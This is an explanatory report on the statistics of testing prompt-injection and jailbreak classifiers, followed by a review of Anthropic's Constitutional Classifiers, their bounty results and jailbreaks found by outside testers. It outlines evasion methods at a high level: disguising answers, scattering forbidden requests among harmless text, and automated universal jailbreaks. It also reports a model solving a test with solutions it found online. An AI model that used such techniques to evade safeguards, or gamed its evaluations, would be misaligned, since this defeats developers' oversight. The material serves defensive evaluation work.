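| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |

A perfect score on a small test is therefore only weak evidence of a very low failure rate. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if the scenarios were independent, that result would only put the failure rate below about 2.3%.

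The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. For example, 6,000 failed injection attempts would give a limit of 0.05%, but Willison (2026) points out that they don't guarantee safety against someone with a more sophisticated method.

How low the limit should be depends on the consequences of a mistake. Suppose an owner thinks a classifier is equally likely to have an unacceptable miss rate of 1% or an acceptable one of 0.5%. If it catches all n attacks in a test, the odds that it is unacceptable are multiplied by (0.99/0.995)^n. Kaur calculates that 138 attacks halve the odds and 915 cut them by a factor of 100. An owner who considers releasing an unacceptable classifier 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one needs the larger test. If the two possible rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, the same standard takes 92,097 attacks. Few owners could collect that many different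 attacks, so most also need other evidence about very rare failures.

### Similar attacks count for less

Variants of one template tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction for this is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of variants of each template and ρ is the correlation between their results. A correlation of 0 means that the results are unrelated, and 1 means that all variants of a template give the same result. Dividing the number of attacks by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attacks that would be equally informative.

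If the 3,000 attacks are 300 variants each of 10 templates, and results for variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.5 = 150.5. The test then provides about as much information as 20 independent attacks, and the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 0.1% to about 14%.

Kaur warns that an effective sample size used in this way is only a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly. One suitable model, the beta-binomial, assumes that each template has its own miss rate. The table compares the two methods for clean tests of 3,000 attacks with a correlation of 0.5.

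| Templates | Variants of each | Effective sample size | Limit from design effect | Limit from beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 10 | 545 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 30 | 194 | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 300 | 20 | 14% | 5% |

The two methods differ by a factor of three in the last row, but the test falls far short of supporting "below 0.1%" by either method.

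The owner can't estimate the correlation from a clean test, because every result is the same. They can estimate it from an earlier version of the classifier that missed some attacks, or assume a high value to be safe. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations in its field between 0 and 0.2. Even at 0.2, the 10 templates would count as only about 49 independent attacks, and variants of one attack may well be more alike than students in the same seminar.

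When a test produces misses, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends widening the margin of error to reflect how closely results agree within each group. This adjustment works less well when there are few groups. In simulations with grouped questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

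Published results often omit the numbers needed for any of these corrections. Kaur reviewed nine safety disclosures from leading AI developers and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and tests. None of the disclosures reported how strongly the results were correlated.

Adaptive attacks are harder to count. Kaur argues that an expert who makes 100 attempts, each building on the last, has run one trial. A second trial needs a different tester who starts over without the first tester's notes.

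A single trial can be strong evidence if the method usually beats weak classifiers and seldom beats strong ones. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a method beats 90% of unacceptable systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a system, the odds that the system is unacceptable fall by a factor of nine. If the method also beat 85% of acceptable systems, its failure would lower the odds by only a third. Testers should therefore try their method on a classifier they know to be weak, because if it fails there, its failure against another classifier is little evidence that the other is strong.

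### What repeated attempts do

A small chance of success grows when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attack has a 0.1% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attacks succeeds is about 63%. A product that receives 50 attacks a day will see 1,000 attacks in 20 days, so a miss rate of 0.1% may be too high if a single success would do serious harm.

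Success rates usually rise more slowly with more attempts than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong injections succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% with ten and 99% with 100. This is likely because some targets are much harder than others, so an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing a hard one.

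Attempt counts also need a description of the setting. According to VentureBeat, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

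An identical attack can work on a later try, because language models vary their answers at random. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that the US government's AI testing institute raised its average success rate from 57% to 80% by repeating attacks. A fine-tuned text classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so resending a blocked attack won't help. But if the classifier misses an attack and the model doesn't follow it the first time, the attacker can keep sending it until the model does.

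Testers can sometimes estimate the risk over far more attempts than they can make. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each test prompt would produce a dangerous answer, even if the model had refused it so far. They used the ten highest probabilities to estimate how the extremes grow with the number of prompts, then extrapolated that trend. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk over 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

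A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the method can reveal a risk that a count of zero failures hides. It assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so it doesn't predict what adaptive attackers will find. A classifier's owner might try something similar by checking how close the scores of caught attacks came to falling below the threshold.

### Measuring effort in hours

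Skilled testers can spend a day planning one attack, so some evaluators measure the time to the first success instead of counting attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long with one model as with another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

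If testers find nothing, the rule of three also gives an upper limit on the hourly success rate. After 300 hours without a success, that limit is about one per 100 hours with 95% confidence, assuming every hour is equally likely to produce one. At that rate, 1,000 people each trying for an hour could still have about ten successes.

A single time to first success is an imprecise measurement. If the average is 10 hours and the chance of success is the same in every hour of testing, 90% of first successes will take between half an hour and 30 hours. The times for two equally strong classifiers would differ by at least a factor of two about two thirds of the time, but by at least a factor of 40 only about 5% of the time. UK AISI's difference is therefore probably real, but a claim that a classifier has become "twice as hard to break" needs results from several independent testers.

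The time needed to break a model's safeguards also depends heavily on the subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harms. Across the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A developer that reports only the time for its best-protected subject will mislead readers about the others.

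Automation can make old measurements of human effort obsolete. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker using it may need little human time, so testers should record computing costs and the number of attempts as well as hours worked.

Testing hours are most useful when the classifier's owner can connect them to the risk of harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this for a product that might help a novice cause large-scale harm. Testers first record how many dangerous requests they can get answered as they spend more time evading the safeguards. Experts then estimate how long novices would keep trying and how likely they would be to succeed.

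Suppose a novice with an unprotected model would have a 20% chance of success after 10 weeks, and the tests suggest that evading the safeguards would take another 6 weeks. With the protected model, the novice would reach the same 20% chance after 16 weeks. If most novices would give up before then, the safeguards have removed much of the risk. The developer releases the model only if the estimated total risk is below a limit chosen in advance.

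Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and some of its assumptions are false. The model also suits slow projects better than attacks that cause harm within minutes, such as an injection that makes an assistant send a file to a stranger.

### Rules to fix before testing

A release rule is a standard the classifier must meet before it can ship. The table shows the results of applying four rules to a hypothetical classifier, assuming the attacks are independent.

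| Rule | Limit fixed in advance | Result | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR in the worst attack family | At least 80%, with 95% confidence | 84 of 100 caught | No |
| FPR on ordinary traffic | At most 1%, with 95% confidence | 140 of 20,000 flagged | Yes |
| Severe findings | None unresolved | One found, fixed and retested | Yes |
| Comparison with the current classifier | Not clearly worse in any family | No clear losses | Yes |

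The classifier fails the first rule even though it caught 84% of the attacks, because a classifier with a true TPR of 80% would do at least that well in about 19% of tests. To pass at 95% confidence, the classifier being tested can miss at most 13 of the 100 attacks.

With small samples, this rule can also reject good classifiers. A classifier with a true TPR of 90% in each of ten families would pass in all ten only about 27% of the time. With 500 attacks per family, the same classifier could miss up to 84 in each and still pass, so it almost certainly would. The number of attacks in each family therefore matters more than the total.

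Repeated testing makes it more likely that an inadequate classifier will pass by luck. A classifier with a true TPR of 80% has about a 5% chance of passing the test for one attack family. If the developer makes ten trivial changes and runs a new test after each, the chance that at least one version passes is nearly 40%. The rules should limit retests or require stronger evidence after a failure.

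The rule on severe findings has no percentage because one attack can be enough to stop a release. If testers can reliably make an assistant send private files to strangers, that attack is just as dangerous however many others are blocked. The owner should define "severe" before testing, since people who want to ship will be tempted to define it narrowly once they see the findings.

Comparing two classifiers takes more data than setting a limit for one. Kaur calculates that testers would need about 3,700 prompts per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Testing both classifiers on the same attacks usually requires fewer prompts. Suppose that of 1,000 attacks, both catch 850, only the new classifier catches 60, only the old one catches 30, and both miss 60. The new classifier's TPR is 91% and the old one's is 88%. If the two were equally good,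 a split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 would occur only about 0.2% of the time. If each classifier were tested on a separate set of 1,000 attacks, a difference in TPR at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

Testers should still check the severity of the 30 attacks that only the old classifier caught.

### Who may waive a rule?

A developer sometimes has good reason to break its own release rules, such as when an old classifier is failing badly and delay would leave users exposed. People who built the new classifier or whose bonuses depend on the launch date shouldn't make that decision. A product manager might reasonably accept a few more false alarms than planned, but waiving a severe finding should require approval from a senior executive who is accountable for the harm and from a safety team that reports separately.

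A waiver should name the failed rule, the reason, the person responsible and an expiry date. It should also require some temporary protection, such as switching off the assistant's ability to send files.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy, which makes an internal group called SAG responsible for judging whether safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements under the policy, but it promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and to share information supporting that claim. Stating this exception in advance is better than inventing one during a launch, but the exception still lets a competitor's conduct weaken the standard.

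### How tests wear out

A test becomes less informative each time developers use it to make decisions. Suppose they build 20 versions of a classifier, all with a true TPR of 80%, and try them on the same 200 attacks. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best will score about 85% by luck. Developers who pick that version and report its score will overstate its TPR by about five points, even if they never trained on the test examples.

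Once a test is public, its examples can also end up in training data. PIGuard's training data, for instance, includes examples from BIPIA. A model with internet access can look up the answers during the test. NIST found four cases in which an OpenAI model solved a cybersecurity exercise by using a solution posted online, three involving GPT-5 and one involving o3.

Eventually, scores reach the ceiling. If one classifier catches 498 of 500 attacks and another catches 499, the test can't show which is better.

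A secret held-out set slows this wear. People who don't build the classifier should keep the set, record every use, and return only a pass or fail, or a result for each attack family. When developers need to see missed attacks to fix them, the testers should move those attacks to an ordinary regression test, which checks that old failures haven't returned, and add new attacks to the held-out set.

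Outsiders can't check the labels in a secret test set or tell whether the test is easy. Kaur suggests that independent bodies hold such sets. Developers can also publish their test sets after retiring them.

Even a test that never leaks needs new attacks, and NIST recommends competitions in which people attack real systems. Clymer and colleagues add that developers should train on their testers' attacks only through the routine patching that will continue after release. Otherwise, the safeguards may learn to stop only those testers.

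Developers should retest after every change, including a new threshold, a reworded judge prompt or a different way of splitting documents, but they don't always need to repeat every test. If the testers have stored each input's score, they can calculate the TPR and FPR at a new threshold without running the classifier again. After a small change to the classifier, developers can run the regression test first and reserve the secret set for versions they intend to release.

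### Official guidance

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps for developers of the most advanced models:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. Describe the planned safeguards, including those that block harmful use, those that control who gets access and those that keep the protection working over time.
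3. Collect evidence that they work, such as red teaming and tests on existing datasets, and have third parties gather or review some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks may appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

UK AISI also recommends asking outsiders to criticise the justification and publishing a redacted version. The requirements in the first step can come from a company's own policies, so two developers could follow all five steps and still accept very different risks.

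In the United States, NIST has drafted voluntary guidance on the misuse of powerful models. TrustThink's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) summarises the second draft, from January 2025. The draft organises its recommendations around seven objectives, which run from identifying possible misuse to monitoring and disclosure.

Outside testing by UK AISI also relies on developers' cooperation. It described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2025 as voluntary. In May 2026, UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing. A partnership can give a developer skilled outside testers, but unless it includes a binding release condition, the developer still decides whether their findings delay a launch.

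## What did Anthropic's tests of its jailbreak classifiers find?

Anthropic has published detailed results for two generations of classifiers that protect its Claude models from jailbreaks. The second generation costs far less to run and is probably harder to break, but testers found so few serious weaknesses that the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Outside experts have also broken at least one version that survived the company's bounty programme.

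### The prototype

Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. A language model uses the list to write training examples (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The developers then translate and reword these examples or add known jailbreak techniques to them. The first generation had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output.

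The prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, and 183 actively participated. Anthropic offered them up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards.

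Anthropic says testers spent more than 3,000 hours, a figure from the cautious end of its estimate. The team estimated the time from usage logs and adjusted it using testers' own reports, which gave 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The testers may have overstated their hours.

None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions, but nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report answered more than five, and no person answered more than six across all their reports.

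The attack in one report had seemed to succeed on everything, but it depended on a bug. The product kept sending up to 128 tokens to the user after the output classifier had flagged the answer. The classifier had caught the attack, so testing it separately from the product would not have revealed the bug.

The team replayed a tenth of the testers' queries to see how much each classifier contributed. The queries succeeded 14% of the time against a model with only its ordinary safety training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The 14% figure is low partly because many testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards.

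The best reports mostly worked by making a question milder or by producing very long answers that happened to cover enough points on the scoring list. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest. The results also depended on the choice of questions, since only four reports answered the hardest question but more than 30 answered the easiest.

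The prototype's biggest problem was that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so Anthropic could not have released it. The test still showed that a very strict system could resist determined attackers for a long time.

### The revised version and the public demonstration

The team next built a cheaper, less strict version that covered only chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's February 2025 announcement, the team tested 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without the classifiers, 86% succeeded, compared with 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7% and the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points.

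Some of these attacks used techniques absent from the training data, and some were meant to evade classifiers, but the test set was static. The team also chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in its jailbreak collection, within limits on false alarms. This choice may have made the result look slightly better.

For a week that month, Anthropic let anyone attack a system focused on chemical weapons. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that a second had a borderline one, because it required feeding in parts of an answer and making changes for several questions. The other two got answers to all eight questions, but neither used a single strategy that met the contest's definition of universal.

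In measuring the effort needed to find that universal jailbreak, Anthropic counts only the 339 people who passed at least one question. They spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Counting all 13,960 users raises the total to over 10,000 hours.

The test conditions were easier than those a real attacker would face. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas an attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in production it could have patched them or investigated users who kept triggering them. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% for one question, but most users ran it again.

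The demonstration doesn't prove that the newer classifiers were weaker than the prototype, which nobody fully beat. The demonstration accounted for 3,700 of about 8,400 hours of testing. If both systems were equally likely to be beaten in any hour, a single universal jailbreak would have turned up in the demonstration about 44% of the time.

### Two weaknesses and a redesign

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that American and British government testers also found vulnerabilities before and after the classifiers went live, including universal jailbreaks. One of these led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of patching a single flaw. The testers had unguarded models, design documents and direct access to classifier scores, which gave them a large advantage over an ordinary attacker.

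Cunningham and colleagues describe two general weaknesses in the first-generation classifiers. Answers could be disguised to fool the output classifier, and attackers could scatter a forbidden request among harmless material so that the input classifier didn't recognise it.

Both methods made the model less capable. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with another. Wrong answers are of little use to an attacker, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that other attacks could weaken the model even less.

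The team responded with the exchange classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation, and then turned it into a cascade to reduce the compute it needed. In the final version, a probe checks each exchange first. If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, the cascade combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier.

| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
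|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 red-team queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The reduction in compute is the most certain result. The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic says it would add only about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

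Another reason to use a probe was that combining it with a small classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, in tests on about 7,000 stored exchanges from red teaming. The probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe and the classifier were less likely to miss the same attacks. The researchers chose the weights that worked best on the test data, but equal weights did almost as well. However, the probe flagged more harmless science questions.

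### What counts as a serious vulnerability?

Cunningham and colleagues gave testers eight forbidden questions. For each question, language models listed the important points in an unguarded model's answer, and a grader counted how many of them appeared in the answer the tester obtained. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the unguarded model's. An attack that passed on more than five questions counted as one "high-risk" vulnerability.

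If the unguarded model scores 12 on every question, an attack that scores 6 on six of the eight questions counts as a serious vulnerability, and so does one that scores 12 on all eight. An attack that scores 12 on five questions and 5 on the other three doesn't count, although it may have revealed more than the first attack. The number of serious vulnerabilities is therefore a rough guide to how much dangerous information attackers obtained.

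It also includes attacks that were not universal. Four of the 13 attacks on the first-generation system passed on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the testers' estimates. One of the two attacks on the exchange classifier passed on all eight after 100 hours, and no attack on the final system did.

### Is the final system harder to break?

The number of vulnerabilities per query suggests steady progress, but the counts are very small. The intervals below use the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. For a count of one, the 95% interval for the expected number is about 0.025 to 5.6. Dividing both ends by 198, the number of queries in thousands, gives the final system's interval per thousand queries.

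| System | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system with probe | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The final system's rate could be about a hundredth of the first generation's, or it could be higher. A direct comparison is more useful, because overlapping intervals don't show that two systems are equal. The final system received 22% of the queries sent to the two. If they were equally strong, there would be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of their 14 vulnerabilities in the final system.

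The evidence for the redesign as a whole is somewhat better. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no stronger than the first generation, a result at least this favourable would occur about 4.5% of the time. But that calculation combines three different designs, so it is little evidence of which is best.

Even these figures imply too much certainty, because the queries weren't independent. By Kaur's reasoning, a campaign by one expert is closer to a single trial than to thousands.

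The test conditions also changed. After testing the first two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones, with their scoring lists, as practice. They raised the maximum reward to $35,000 but paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Sending queries no longer used up testers' credits.

Practice material and a larger prize should have helped testers beat the later systems, but the other changes could have made those systems look stronger. Testers who don't use up credits may send more queries for each jailbreak they find, and lower rewards for partial success may discourage reports of attacks that work on only six questions. The totals don't show which effect was larger.

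The systems also guarded different models, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the first to Sonnet 4.5 for the last. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the switch from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 between the first two systems made little difference, because a system's resistance to attack depends mostly on its classifiers. The thresholds for those two systems did target the same refusal rate, 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so the exchange classifier didn't get its lower vulnerability rate by being set to refuse more.

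The time that testers needed doesn't show whether the final system is stronger, either. Its one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, which according to the paper is longer than the fastest discovery in any other system. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if both systems are equally strong. The five vulnerabilities in the two-stage cascade took an average of 33 hours, longer than the one in the final system.

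The absence of a universal jailbreak in 198,000 queries to the final system is weak evidence that it is more robust than the first generation. Testers found four in the first generation in 695,000 queries. At that rate, they would find none in 198,000 queries about a third of the time.

The cascade shows that such a clean result can be misleading, because a bounty measures only what its participants can do, and more capable attackers could do better. Cunningham and colleagues presented the cascade as production-grade in one conference abstract, reporting that no attack in over 560,000 queries got answers to all eight questions comparable in detail to an unguarded model's. A footnote in their full paper adds that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

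### Did false alarms really fall by 87%?

Anthropic says the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than the original system's. That calculation uses the 0.38% figure from 2025. The fall would be only 32% from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues report for the first generation, but the two older figures measure different things.

| | 0.38% | 0.073% |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Increase in refusals over an unguarded model | Share of queries the system refused |
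| Data | 5,000 sampled conversations | First week of production traffic after release |
| Forbidden subject | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Model guarded | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |

The 0.38% amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic said at the time that the increase was not statistically significant. A sample of that size is also too small to measure very low rates precisely. If a classifier refused 0.05% of conversations, the sample would contain only two or three refusals on average.

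The false-positive rate also depends on the classifier's subject and threshold. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the full range of weapons, the rate on production traffic was about 1.74%. Their limits for the chemical-weapons version allowed a rate of up to 5% on single questions from WildChat. The first-generation system in the 2026 comparison had a limit of 0.1%, and this stricter limit probably explains much of the difference between 0.38% and 0.073%.

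The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged roughly one in 110 of those exchanges. At a million queries a day, that would mean 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals daily. Some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks, so the false-positive rate could be slightly lower than 0.05%.

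This is good evidence that the final system would rarely interrupt ordinary users. But it doesn't show that the last redesign reduced false alarms, because the two intermediate systems had lower refusal rates, 0.038% and 0.036%. These rates come from different periods and partly from different models, so a change in traffic could explain the final system's higher rate. The average also hides differences between users. Sharma and colleagues found that the 2025 classifiers raised refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions.

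### Results since January 2026

Outside testers have continued to get past the classifiers. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that its automated testing produced a universal jailbreak of a deployed version of Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic confirmed that the jailbreak would have met its bounty's standard and has since taken measures against it. The research took months, and UK AISI notes that the classifiers are meant to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets.

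Anthropic used the same two-stage approach for the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, published in June, calls breaking the classifiers "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The company expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts.

UK AISI's interim results in the same document are less reassuring. Its testers needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete long tasks. UK AISI warns against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other systems, because the testers had little time and had to adapt their methods to a new kind of test.

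The classifiers did well when nobody was trying to evade them. In a benchmark of the model's ability to exploit software flaws, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99%). However, the flag came after an average of 27 turns, and the true-positive rate doesn't measure how much harmful work the model had done by then.

People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic's draft severity scale, published after the June suspension, could make such disputes easier to settle. It has five levels, from "informational" to "critical", each meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

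By September, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). This does not rule out that testers found jailbreaks at the level below, "high". The new classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they were still more likely to block a request than those on Claude Opus 5, another current model.

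Anthropic has also added a check that runs after Claude answers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes asking the model to assess its own conversation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labeled high priority. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for misuse that both missed.

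Since June, the new check has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, and Anthropic has used it to improve its other classifiers. The check assesses an answer after the user has received it, so it can't block that answer. But it can help Anthropic find people who keep misusing the model and provide new examples for the next round of testing.
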